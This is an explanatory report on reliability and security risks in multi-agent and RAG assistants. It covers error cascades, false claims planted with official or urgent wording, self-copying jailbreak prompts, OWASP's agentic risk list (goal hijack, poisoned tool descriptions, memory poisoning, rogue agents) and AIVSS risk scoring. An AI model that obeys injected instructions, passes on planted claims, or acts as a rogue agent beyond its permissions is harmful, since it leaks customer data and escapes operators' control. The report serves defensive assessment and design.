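A cascade of errors can be accidental, starting with a mistake such as an outdated wiki page or a fact the model made up, or induced, starting with something an attacker planted. Both kinds spread the same way after the first step, because later agents receive only the text, not the reason it was written.

Suppose a wiki page gives the wrong VPN address. The agent that sorts incoming mail retrieves the page and repeats the address in its summary. The agent that writes replies receives only the summary, so it puts the address in a ticket and sends it to the customer. The closed thread is then archived, and the next search on the subject finds both the wiki page and the thread. They seem to confirm each other, although the thread's address came from the page. The assistant may also save the address in its long-term memory.

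An error can also repeat within a single agent. Mishra and colleagues describe how an agent's working memory holds its own conclusions as well as its search results. The wrong address can so appear in the prompt twice, once as a retrieved fact and again as the agent's own apparent conclusion.

The wording of an error strongly affects whether it spreads, and an attacker can choose that wording. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inserted false claims into the messages of six popular multi-agent frameworks. Plainly stated claims seldom reached the final output, except in calculation tasks on one framework, where they did 47% of the time. Claims presented as official or urgent reached it in 77% to 100% of runs on five of the frameworks and in 32% to 52% on the sixth. An honest mistake can spread in the same way if it looks official, as an outdated page on a company's own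 wiki does.

### Failures without an attacker

Multi-agent systems often fail even when nobody is attacking them. In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted these failures into 14 types in three groups, based on records of runs from seven frameworks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the groups' shares as 42% for poor specification (such as ambiguous prompts and badly defined roles), 37% for agents working at cross purposes, and 21% for inadequate checking. Better checking might also have caught some failures in the first two groups, so the 21% doesn't measure how many failures it would prevent.

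*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the taxonomy to classify cases in which agents worked together to estimate probabilities. In one case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. In another, the agents criticised each other's answers and dropped a correct minority view under pressure to agree, so discussion intended as a remedy for errors can also introduce them.

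### How a planted error moves between agents

Xie and colleagues model the spread of a false claim in much the same way as epidemiologists model a disease. Let sᵢ(t) be the chance that agent i relies on the claim in round t. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that an agent accepts the claim from one such message, and δ is the chance that an agent relying on the claim drops it. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that newly accept it.

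Xie and colleagues fitted the model to a layout in which agents exchange messages freely and got a β of 0.37. An agent that reads three others, all relying on the claim, would then have a 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%, chance of accepting it. Across four layouts, the fitted δ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped a claim they had accepted.

The model also gives a condition for a small error to start growing:

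βρ > δ

The spectral radius of the network, ρ, tends to be larger when agents have more connections. The condition is only a rough guide, and Xie and colleagues call it a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. For example, in a chain where messages travel one way, ρ is zero, yet an error can still pass from the first agent to the last.

In the main experiment on accidental errors, the first agent's instructions included a false notice that a data source had moved. On five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, in some cases even though one of them was a reviewer. Because agents are supposed to trust their instructions, this experiment is better evidence of how far an error spreads once accepted than of how readily agents accept claims from unknown sources.

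In the two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, an error planted in the central agent reached all the agents, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7% of them in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared an error that all the agents see with an error that only one sees. They tested three Qwen models in six layouts on HotpotQA questions. A factual error in the shared input lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points for an error in one agent's input. If every agent at the help desk searches the same wiki, a wrong page is closer to the shared case.

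The largest model was the most accurate when no errors were present, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input. The agents' layout also mattered. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when the agents formed a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% when they revised their work in rounds of feedback.

### Whether the layout protects the system

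Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, made messages disappear, arrive late, lose part of their content or carry corrupted information. They tested 100 tasks, three models and three layouts in more than 29,000 runs. Under these faults, the flat layout completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential layout and 3.2% for the hierarchical.

The flat layout did better because a worker's evidence went straight to the coordinator as well as to a checking agent, whereas in the other two layouts it reached the final decision only through the checker. When the finished evidence got lost on its way to the checker, the flat layout succeeded about 66 percentage points more often. When the fault came earlier, before the evidence existed on both routes, the advantage was less than one point. Switching to the flat layout recovered 19% to 27% of failed runs, compared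 with at most 4.5% for switching models.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), which used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, ranks the layouts differently. Faulty agents lowered accuracy by 5.5 points in a hierarchy, 10.5 in a flat layout and 23.7 in a line. Its hierarchy included a senior agent that saw several versions of each answer from different agents, whereas the hierarchy in the 2026 study passed evidence along a single route. Both results are consistent with the idea that a layout is safer when correct information can reach the final decision by more than one path.

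Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and agent layouts in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. By their measure of errors in the run records, agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, while agents under a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. This fits the experiment by Xie and colleagues, in which errors spread little from workers, since a central agent can stop a worker's error, though it can also spread its own.

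Separate agents failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63% of tasks against 53%), so the figure of 17.2 is not a ratio of their failure rates. Error amplification no longer predicted performance to a statistically significant degree once the researchers accounted for other features of how the agents coordinated. Using several agents changed performance by between −70% and +81%, with an average close to zero, so adding agents is not a general remedy for unreliability.

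*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports more encouraging results. In its tests, where some members of each group were faulty, groups of language-model agents were more reliable than groups of traditional software agents across various layouts. That comparison doesn't show that either kind is reliable enough for a particular job.

### Prompts that copy themselves

A false claim usually spreads because later agents need it for their work. A self-replicating prompt also makes each agent pass on the prompt itself. Greshake and colleagues warned of email worms of this kind in 2023. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites a later experiment, Agent Smith, in which a jailbreak spread among agents that interacted in random pairs. This is evidence that the mechanism can work in an experiment, but it is weaker evidence about business systems,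 where agents don't meet at random and software can restrict which agents exchange messages.

### Checks between steps

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that screens each message before the next agent receives it. A model splits the message into claims, and software compares each one with a record of confirmed claims. The defence sends contradicted claims back to be rewritten, with the conflicting evidence attached. Depending on the setting, it looks up uncertain claims or forwards them with a warning.

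They compared three settings with other defences, using one framework for each of three layouts. The averages across the attacks were:

| Defence | Runs with no false claim in the final output | Runs that were also usable | Tokens per clean, usable run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim screening, uncertain claims forwarded | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
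| Claim screening, claims from central agents looked up | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim screening, all uncertain claims looked up | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| A guardrail that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| A guard on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The guardrail and the guard kept most final outputs clean, but mainly by preventing the system from finishing its work. Looking up only the uncertain claims from central agents worked almost as well as looking up all uncertain claims, and used about half the tokens. A company with a limited budget should therefore start by checking claims from the agents whose output reaches the most other agents.

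In a separate test, the system identified false claims but did not block them, and only 3% of runs ended clean, about the same as with no defence. A logged warning that nobody acts on would probably do as little to protect the help desk.

The screening was less reliable on the LangGraph framework, where 58% to 86% of runs stayed clean when the false claims looked official or urgent. The attackers did not adapt to the defence. The system also looked up claims in a knowledge base the researchers had built, and a company may have no such reference for its own new or changing facts.

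Checking each agent's output can also blame the wrong agent, since an agent may produce bad work only because it received bad work. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent at a time and tried to identify it. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most was right 43% of the time, compared with 77% for a method that subtracted the effects of upstream errors.

### Checkers that share the error

A checker built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. Both may have learned the same outdated fact or may rely on the same official-looking page. Suppose half of all errors in the opening example are shared, and the check misses all of these but still catches four out of five of the rest. It then catches only 40% of errors overall, and the 20-step task succeeds 54% of the time instead of 82%.

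The evidence for this objection is mostly indirect. Self-review performed poorly in tests by Xie and colleagues. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck their running totals before each new turn, Gemma 3 models improved at first but used up their context sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote over many answers from one model also helped only slightly.

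None of these tests measured how often two different models make the same mistake, so it is unclear how much a company would gain by buying its checker from another vendor. A checker is more reliable when it has information that the agent lacked. For example, an ordinary program could compare any VPN address in an outgoing message with a list that only the network team can edit.

### Independent sources

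The same reasoning applies to sources. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three copy their answer from one wiki page, the majority is wrong whenever the page is. At the help desk, an archived thread that repeats the wiki isn't a second source, and the assistant can detect this only if the system records where the thread's information came from.

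Zhou and colleagues found that a system could replace missing or inconsistent evidence if it could still reach an unaffected source, but not if the same fault affected every route. Retrieving more doesn't necessarily add independent evidence. Yu and colleagues raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points by giving retrieved documents to one well-chosen agent, but they used clean inputs, so the result doesn't show that retrieval can correct a planted error.

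### Typed messages

Agents usually exchange free text, which can lose an important detail and still read well. Of the failures for which Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, but zero when the final handoff of evidence never arrived. These silent failures were only slightly less common in the flat layout (16.6% of runs) than in the sequential one (17.6%).

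A typed message has fixed fields, such as the answer, its source and the date, and ordinary software can reject it if a field is empty. This would have helped in one run that Zhou and colleagues describe, where the checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The answer was correct, and the run counted as a failure only because the evidence was missing, so a silent failure doesn't always mean a wrong answer. A typed message doesn't protect against a false address in the right field.

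### Limits on retries and spending

Agents can waste money or repeat actions when a step keeps failing. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents in working products, including runaway loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets. The program that runs the agent can prevent the worst of these by enforcing limits on steps, retries and tokens, regardless of the model's output.

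Retries are still worth having. When Zhou and colleagues tested protections on 106 failed runs, resending messages and suppressing duplicates recovered 68%, and checking the evidence recovered the other 32%, with no overlap. Suppressing duplicates matters because the first request may have worked even if its confirmation was lost. If each request carries its own identifier, the help desk's software can detect a repeat and avoid issuing the same refund twice.

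### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a software rule that stops an activity after repeated failures or unusual behaviour. In the screening system of Xie and colleagues, an agent gets a fixed number of chances to rewrite a rejected claim. After that, the system drops the claim if it still contradicts the record of confirmed facts. If the claim is unresolved, the system forwards it with a warning but does not add it to the record.

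A help desk could apply the same idea to its outgoing messages, for instance by pausing them when the assistant suddenly starts sending a new login address to dozens of customers. This works without anyone knowing in advance that the address is false. It would also pause messages when the company really changes its login address, so someone has to be available to restart them.

### Reversible actions

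Some errors will get through, and the damage then depends partly on what the company can undo. Xie and colleagues found that workflows produced an average of one round of contaminated work before a correction at the second step, and 3.9 rounds before a correction at the sixth. The number rises largely because the measure counts all the bad material produced before the correction, but it still indicates how much there is to clean up.

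Cleaning up after an error requires a record of what each step changed and a way to reverse it. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work on travel bookings, in which a flight cancellation left agents with conflicting reservations and no way to roll them back. At the help desk, software can reopen a ticket or restore a wiki page, but nobody can reliably recall an email from a customer's inbox. The assistant could therefore save its replies as drafts and send them only after the other steps pass their checks or a person approves them.

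## How the risks are classified and scored

Classifications name each kind of risk, which helps a company work out which ones apply to its assistant. Scores are meant to help it decide which to deal with first, since it can't fix every weakness at once. For RAG and agents, the classifications are already useful as checklists, but the scores often look more precise than the judgements behind them.

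### Lists of risks

OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications, which contains the entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, covers plain chatbots as well as agents. In December 2025 OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its entries, with an example of each at the help desk, are:

| Entry | Example at the help desk |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | A customer's email makes the assistant forward another customer's ticket |
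| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | An attacker gets the assistant to send spam with its own mail tool |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The assistant uses an administrator's access to answer an ordinary employee |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A parcel-tracking tool arrives with hostile instructions in its description |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The assistant runs a program attached to an email |
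| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | The assistant saves a stranger's false address for a supplier |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | The agent that writes replies accepts a message from a program posing as the agent that sorts mail |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A wrong VPN address passes from the wiki into a summary, a reply and the archive |
| ASI09 Human–agent trust exploitation | An employee approves a fraudulent refund because the assistant recommends it |
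| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent goes on working towards a harmful goal outside anyone's control |

The entries overlap. If the assistant saves a false supplier address from an email and another agent then sends a contract there, the incident involves both memory poisoning and a cascading failure, and arguably a goal hijack too. In the guide to its scoring system, OWASP links memory poisoning to both cascading failures and goal hijacking. It also treats a rogue agent as the result of other failures, such as weak access control, rather than a separate flaw. Two people could reasonably file the same incident under different entries, so the list works better as a checklist than as a way to count incidents.

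MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, maintains a different kind of catalogue, ATLAS, which describes how attackers proceed against AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Both sort attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are the methods used to reach them. At the help desk, getting a hostile email into the archive would serve one tactic, and sending out a customer's thread would serve another. This breakdown by stage makes ATLAS useful for planning a test or reconstructing an incident.

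*Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues, 2024) points out that neither ATLAS nor OWASP's list for language-model applications shows how severe each risk is for a particular group, such as developers or end users. ATLAS also covers machine learning in general and, according to Nouyep and colleagues, doesn't model the stages of a RAG pipeline or which attacks apply to each kind of deployment.

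### From entry point to harm

Nouyep and colleagues built a classification for RAG that tries to fill this gap. They call it a meta-model because it specifies which types of element a security model must contain and how they relate. In this model, a RAG system exposes surfaces, the places where an attacker can reach it. Surfaces enable attacks, which exploit weaknesses and create risks. Each risk affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Mitigations are linked to the risks they reduce and, if they are preventive, to the weaknesses they remove.

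For corpus poisoning, the chain starts at the surface where documents enter. The attack exploits insufficient verification of data authenticity, listed as CWE-345 in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. The resulting risk is to the integrity of the corpus, and the researchers found 11 mitigations for it.

They filled in the model from 43 publications, which gave them 8 surfaces, 38 attacks, 12 weaknesses, 41 risks and 72 mitigations. The part that matters most to a company is a filter that removes or relabels risks according to six properties of a deployment:

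- the type of RAG system (text only, built on a knowledge graph, or able to handle images and other media)
- the source of its documents
- its exposure to the network
- whether it remembers conversations
- where the language model runs
- whether it can take actions

Suppose the help-desk assistant handles only text, runs on a cloud provider's model and has the other features described so far. The filter then removes five of the 41 risks, one specific to knowledge graphs and four to media other than text, leaving 36. It also marks three confidentiality risks as worse because an outside provider processes the data. Even the most closed text-only system, with no memory and no network exposure, would still face 33 risks. Nouyep and colleagues say the filter is mainly useful for telling risks apart, since it removes so few.

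Some of the filter's rules are too simple for a real company. The filter marks four poisoning risks as reduced when all documents come from inside the organisation, but any employee can edit the help desk's wiki. If a system can take actions, the filter adds a surface but no risks, because none of the catalogued attacks use that surface. The help desk's risk profile would therefore be the same before and after the assistant gained the ability to send messages.

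The catalogue also treats each attack separately, so it can't represent a combination such as EchoLeak, which combined an injected instruction with data theft. One person did the coding, and nobody has yet tested the model on a working deployment. Nouyep and colleagues checked the model's coverage against the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for language-model applications and found that it fully covered seven of the ten entries, although OWASP (2026) had already released a newer edition.

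The catalogue still shows where research is missing. Of the 43 publications, 31 are mainly about attacks and nine about defences. Five risks have no documented mitigation, and three of them concern the system's answers, including subtle advertising and contradictions between retrieved documents.

### Matching risks to mitigations

*Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler tool, a matrix with 11 risks as rows and 13 mitigations as columns. A cross means the mitigation helps with the risk. Embedding inversion, for example, has crosses for anonymising the data, replacing names with pseudonyms, using synthetic data, running the models in-house and adding noise.

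This risk matrix doesn't rate likelihood or impact, as some risk matrices do. It also doesn't show how well a mitigation works, because a weak defence gets the same cross as a complete one. False documents, injected instructions and indirect jailbreaks (retrieved text that gets the model to produce harmful content) have the same seven crosses. One of these is for reranking, although in the test by Yang and colleagues, an attack designed to get past a reranker still succeeded 63% of the time.

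The questions that accompany the matrix may be more useful than the crosses in it. Ammann and colleagues suggest asking who uses the system, where it runs, how it obtains its documents and who can change them. They consider knowledge corruption relevant if untrusted users can alter the data, but not if only trusted administrators can. Asking who can change the documents is a better test than asking whether they are internal, because it alerts the assessor to the help desk's openly editable wiki. The result still depends on who counts as trusted, and an administrator's account can be compromised.

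### Likelihood times impact

To rank risks, most methods estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do:

risk = likelihood × impact

OWASP's older Risk Rating Methodology, which Pankajakshan and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, estimates likelihood and impact separately, each from eight factors scored from 0 to 9. The likelihood factors include the attacker's skill and motive, how easy the flaw is to find and exploit, and how likely the company is to notice an attack. The impact factors include loss of confidentiality, financial damage and harm to the company's reputation. An assessor averages each set of scores, weighting the factors if the company wants.

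Averaging can hide a severe impact. If a thief copies the whole customer list but changes nothing and leaves a clear trail, the four technical impact factors might score 9, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 2.25, which looks minor. Weighting the factors can correct this, but only if the assessor anticipates the problem.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed at Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university. The framework lists possible risks for each of an agent's capabilities, such as searching the web or running code. An assessor scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact (minimal to catastrophic) and from 1 to 5 for likelihood (very rare to very likely). The company chooses a minimum for each score, and only risks that reach both minimums require controls.

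One of their worked examples is an imaginary research agent that searches the web. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 for impact, because the harm could spread beyond the system and damage the company's reputation. It scores 5 for likelihood, because real cases have shown that it works and the attacker needs no access to the system. The imaginary company's minimums are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. These minimums cut the list from 38 possible risks to ten, with 17 controls to put in place.

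The same scales can score the risk that a hostile email makes the help-desk assistant send one customer's support thread to a stranger. A reasonable impact score is 4, since the leak exposes personal data and may bring legal duties, though it involves only one thread. A likelihood of 4 is easier to defend than the 5 that the reasoning in the research-agent example would give. Anyone can email the help desk, and researchers have stolen data from commercial assistants in this way, but some recent models resist nearly all standard attacks. On a grid that multiplies the scores, the result is 16 out of 25. If a person had to approve every outgoing message that contained customer data, likelihood might drop to 2 and the result to 8.

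Another assessor could give the same evidence a 3 for likelihood. The product would then be 12, which may not change much, but with minimums of 3 and 4, the likelihood score would be too low and the risk would fall off the list and require no controls. Khoo and colleagues' own examples leave room for such disagreement. For an agent that builds web apps, they rate the likelihood of it deleting database tables or files at 4 out of 5, yet describe such failures as relatively rare and hard to reproduce.

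Both ways of combining the scores underrate rare disasters. Multiplying them gives a catastrophic but very rare event 5 × 1 = 5, the same as a trivial but almost certain annoyance. With separate minimums, the catastrophic event is excluded because its likelihood is too low. A company using either method would need to separately review any risk it scored 5 for impact, such as the loss of its entire customer list.

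### CVSS and the uplift for agents

Security teams rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 on CVSS, and Microsoft used the same scale for EchoLeak. The score depends on how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 records harm to the flawed system separately from harm to other systems it connects to, which is useful for agents that can reach many systems.

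OWASP is concerned that the same flaw can do more damage in an agent. A database flaw in a passive reporting tool might let an attacker read records, but in an agent it might also let them have the records interpreted and emailed to a competitor without further work. The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises the CVSS score to reflect this. OWASP released version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and the security vendor Spektion still listed it as the current version in mid-2026.

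The calculation has two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The term 10 − CVSS is the difference between the CVSS score and the maximum score of 10. The factor sum, which ranges from 0 to 10, determines how much of that difference the agent's features add to the score. To calculate the sum, an assessor gives each of ten features 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present, then adds the values.

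The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to exploit it, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP uses 0.97 by default because many attacks on agents are written in plain language and anyone can reuse them with little effort. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong. The final score is rated Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) or Critical (9.0 to 10).

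### OWASP's poisoned-RAG example

One of OWASP's examples concerns a company whose public-relations agent relies on a RAG database. A disgruntled employee with high privileges poisons the database, and the agent leaks internal information as a result. The CVSS score is only 5.8, because the attacker needs inside access and the attack is complicated. OWASP then scores the ten features:

| Feature | What earns a full point | OWASP's score |
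|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without human approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Acts directly on plain-language prompts | 1.0 |
| Context | Bases decisions on broad information about its surroundings | 1.0 |
| Non-determinism | Varies widely in what it does, with weak limits | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted | 1.0 |
| Persistence | Keeps memory between sessions | 1.0 |
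| Identity | Can take on other roles or cross between customers | 0.0 |
| Multiple agents | Works in complex arrangements with other agents | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1.0 |

The sum is 7.5. With the default threat multiplier,

uplift = (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06

The example assumes no mitigation, so the final score is 5.8 + 3.06 = 8.86, which rounds to 8.9. This raises the flaw from Medium to High, just short of Critical. If attackers were already using the flaw, the threat multiplier would be 1.00 and the score would round to 9.0. The CVSS part would probably be higher for the help desk, because customers can get text into the archive without special privileges.

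The cascading-failure example works the same way. An attacker sends a message through a customer-facing agent, which passes it on unharmed, and the agents downstream go wrong. The CVSS score of 7.1 and a factor sum of 8.0 give a final score of 9.4.

### How well the method holds up

The arithmetic in OWASP's examples is correct, but the scores depend heavily on a few judgements, most of all the mitigation factor. Strong mitigation cuts the poisoned-RAG score from 8.9 to 5.9, and partial mitigation cuts it to 7.4. Scores are capped at 10 before mitigation, so a strongly mitigated flaw can score at most 6.7, in the upper part of the Medium band. This limit applies even to OWASP's example of an agent that shuts down a city's water supply.

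An assessor who wanted a lower score would therefore start by rating the controls "strong". OWASP reserves that rating for validated controls that work reliably under real conditions, and it sensibly assumes no mitigation unless the assessor shows otherwise. However, many of the defences described so far did well against old attacks but poorly against attacks designed to evade them, so two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a control qualifies. OWASP calls the 0.67 a provisional figure, chosen by consensus, and plans to adjust it once companies report how well their mitigations work.

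The mitigation factor also conflicts with the rest of the design. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, with an agent's features adding to it. But the factor multiplies the total, so strong mitigation can bring the result well below the CVSS score. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, a CVSS score of 9.4 becomes 9.9 without mitigation and would become 6.6 with strong mitigation. OWASP warns against comparing the two kinds of score directly, but a company that compared the 6.6 with CVSS scores for its other software could conclude that the agent made the flaw less serious.

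Without mitigation, seven of OWASP's ten example flaws are Critical and the other three are High. Under CVSS alone, three of the same ten are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equal, so a company with all ten flaws would give seven of them equal top priority.

The examples illustrate OWASP's ten core risks, so some bunching is natural. But the formula itself causes much of it. For an agent with the factor sum in the poisoned-RAG example, the unmitigated score simplifies to

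score = 7.275 + 0.2725 × CVSS

A flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 would then score 7.3, which is High. Any flaw with a CVSS score of 6.2 or more would be Critical. OWASP scores the features separately for each flaw, so a minor flaw that has little to do with the agent's powers should get a lower factor sum. An assessor who scored the agent once and reused the sum for every flaw would rate almost none of them as minor.

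Strong mitigation would put all ten of OWASP's examples in the Medium band, which also removes the differences between them. The band then depends more on the assessor's view of the controls than on the flaw.

Some of the feature scores are also questionable. The poisoned-RAG example gives the agent a full point for self-modification because retrieval changes the agent's own context. Retrieval changes what the model reads, but it doesn't alter the agent's tools, control flow or code, which OWASP's own rubric requires for a full point. The corrupted database also helps earn full points for context and persistence, so the same fact counts three times. Scoring self-modification as 0 lowers the result from 8.9 to 8.4. The band stays the same here, but a change of that size would move many of the Critical examples down to High if they started near the boundary.

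It can also be unclear how to classify a control. Suppose the company required a person to approve everything the public-relations agent published. An assessor could record this as an absence of autonomy, which would lower the score to 8.4, or as strong mitigation, which would lower it to 5.9, even though the control and its effect on the attacker are the same.

In a December 2025 survey, OWASP's own contributors ranked the risks differently from the scores in its worked examples. They put goal manipulation among the three most severe of OWASP's ten core risks and cascading failures near the bottom. In the examples, goal manipulation has the lowest score, 7.1, and cascading failures have 9.4. This is partly because OWASP chose a mild case of goal manipulation, in which an assistant gives inaccurate results, which suggests that a score applies to one scenario and is a limited guide to the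 whole category.

OWASP rightly warns against averaging AIVSS scores, because an increase from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as one from 9 to 10. A company that reported its average score to its board would be giving it a meaningless number. The same objection applies to the formula's factor sum, which adds ten rough judgements and gives a point for opacity the same weight as a point for tools, although OWASP offers no evidence that they are equivalent.

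### Severity and likelihood

CVSS measures how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much harm that would do, so a high score doesn't mean that an attack is likely. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, for example, but it has no known victims.

AIVSS accounts for likelihood only slightly, through the threat multiplier. If the poisoned-RAG attack were purely theoretical, its score would fall from 8.9 to 7.4, which is still High. The score is otherwise the same for a ten-person firm whose staff trust each other and a firm with 50,000 employees, although a disgruntled insider is much more likely at the larger firm.

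The difference affects where a company should spend its money. Suppose attacks on one flaw cost $1 million each but happen only once in 200 years on average, while attacks on another cost $500 each and happen every week. The expected losses are $5,000 a year for the severe flaw and $26,000 a year for the mild one. The company may still want to fix the severe flaw first if it couldn't survive the loss, but it couldn't see this tradeoff from a severity score alone.

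Likelihood is harder to estimate than severity. An engineer can read an assistant's permissions to work out what it could leak, but the number of people who will try to make it leak depends on their motives and alternatives. Laboratory success rates help estimate likelihood only in part, because they leave out how often anyone attempts the attack. Incident counts could supply that figure, but they are incomplete.

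### The case for a rough scale

Even with so many doubtful inputs, a shared scale is useful because it makes disagreements easier to find. Engineers who relied on their judgement alone would still be ranking the risks, but without writing down their reasons. When Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak different scores, anyone could trace the gap to two specific inputs. If two people at the help desk gave different scores because they disagreed about whether the assistant acted without approval, that gap could be traced in the same way.

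The breakdown of a score can also help identify what to fix, even if the score itself is inexact. In OWASP's example of goal manipulation, a flaw with a CVSS score of only 2.1 rises to 7.1, almost entirely because of the agent's features. Patching the flaw would barely change the risk, so OWASP concludes that the company should restrict the agent, for instance by limiting its autonomy, tools or memory.

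These benefits require only a rough scale. A help desk could give each risk a severity band and a separate likelihood from 1 to 5, with a sentence of evidence for each. The stolen support thread might be "High, 4: anyone can email us, and the assistant sends replies without approval". The company could then vary each score by one point and look more closely at any risks that change position in the list. If it also used AIVSS, it would make sense to record the scores before and after mitigation, so that overestimating the controls wouldn't hide a dangerous flaw.

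OWASP's team is also working on a method adapted from Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, in which an organisation follows a decision tree to decide what to do instead of relying on a single number. OWASP intends the trees to be used with AIVSS bands, so two companies with the same High score could make different decisions about how soon to act.

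## What incident records say about likelihood

A likelihood score should reflect how often attacks happen outside laboratories. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 draws on the largest attempt to count them. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes alone. For the 2026 edition, the project's leaders gathered 7,714 records from public databases and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. The votes account for three quarters of the ranking and the records for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, a security vendor, the leaders kept the records' share low so that one noisy year of data couldn't override practitioners' judgement.

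### Where votes and records disagree

Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, describe the method. They lead the list but published this analysis separately from it. OWASP credits hundreds of experts with the 2026 edition, but the vote came from about 29 people, who scored 20 candidate risks for importance. Three language models sorted the records into the same 20 categories, and a statistical model adjusted the counts for sorting errors. Some of the largest disagreements were:

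| Risk | Rank by votes | Rank by records (90% range) | Place in the published list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4–18) | 1 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 (6–20) | No separate entry |
| Exploitation of MCP tools | 7 | 16 (6–20) | No separate entry |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) | 7 |

If ranked by incident records alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten, although its rank is so uncertain that fourth place is also plausible. Lambros and Wilson measured the agreement between the rankings from votes and from records on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They found 0.20, with a 90% range from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may agree no better than chance.

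Misinformation ranks high partly because the corpus contains many reports of deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation, so its rank is poor evidence of how often a help desk's assistant gives wrong answers.

The records contain almost no usable evidence about vector weaknesses or data poisoning. Only about one in eight of the records that the models filed under vector and embedding weaknesses belonged there. The models confused the category with data poisoning and with general data-integrity problems. A false wiki page about VPN passwords could count as either a vector weakness or data poisoning. Lambros and Wilson couldn't estimate how many real cases the models had missed in either category, so the published rankings for both (ninth for vector weaknesses, fifth for data and model poisoning) come from the votes alone. The ninth place reflects the opinion of about 29 people and doesn't show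 that attacks on vector databases are rare.

### What the records count

About 95% of the "incidents" in OWASP's corpus are software flaws that somebody found, whether or not anyone exploited them. Of the 6,639 records, 6,297 came from three vulnerability databases (CVE, GitHub's advisories and OSV), and the other 342 came from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving AI. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability databases, which describe potential weaknesses, from incident databases, which describe what happened and who suffered. EchoLeak, which has a CVE number but no known victims, would count as much as a real theft.

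The corpus is also broader than its name suggests. Lambros and Wilson collected records by searching for AI-related keywords, which brought in software unrelated to language models. The three models' consensus placed 2,394 records, more than a third of the total, outside all 20 categories.

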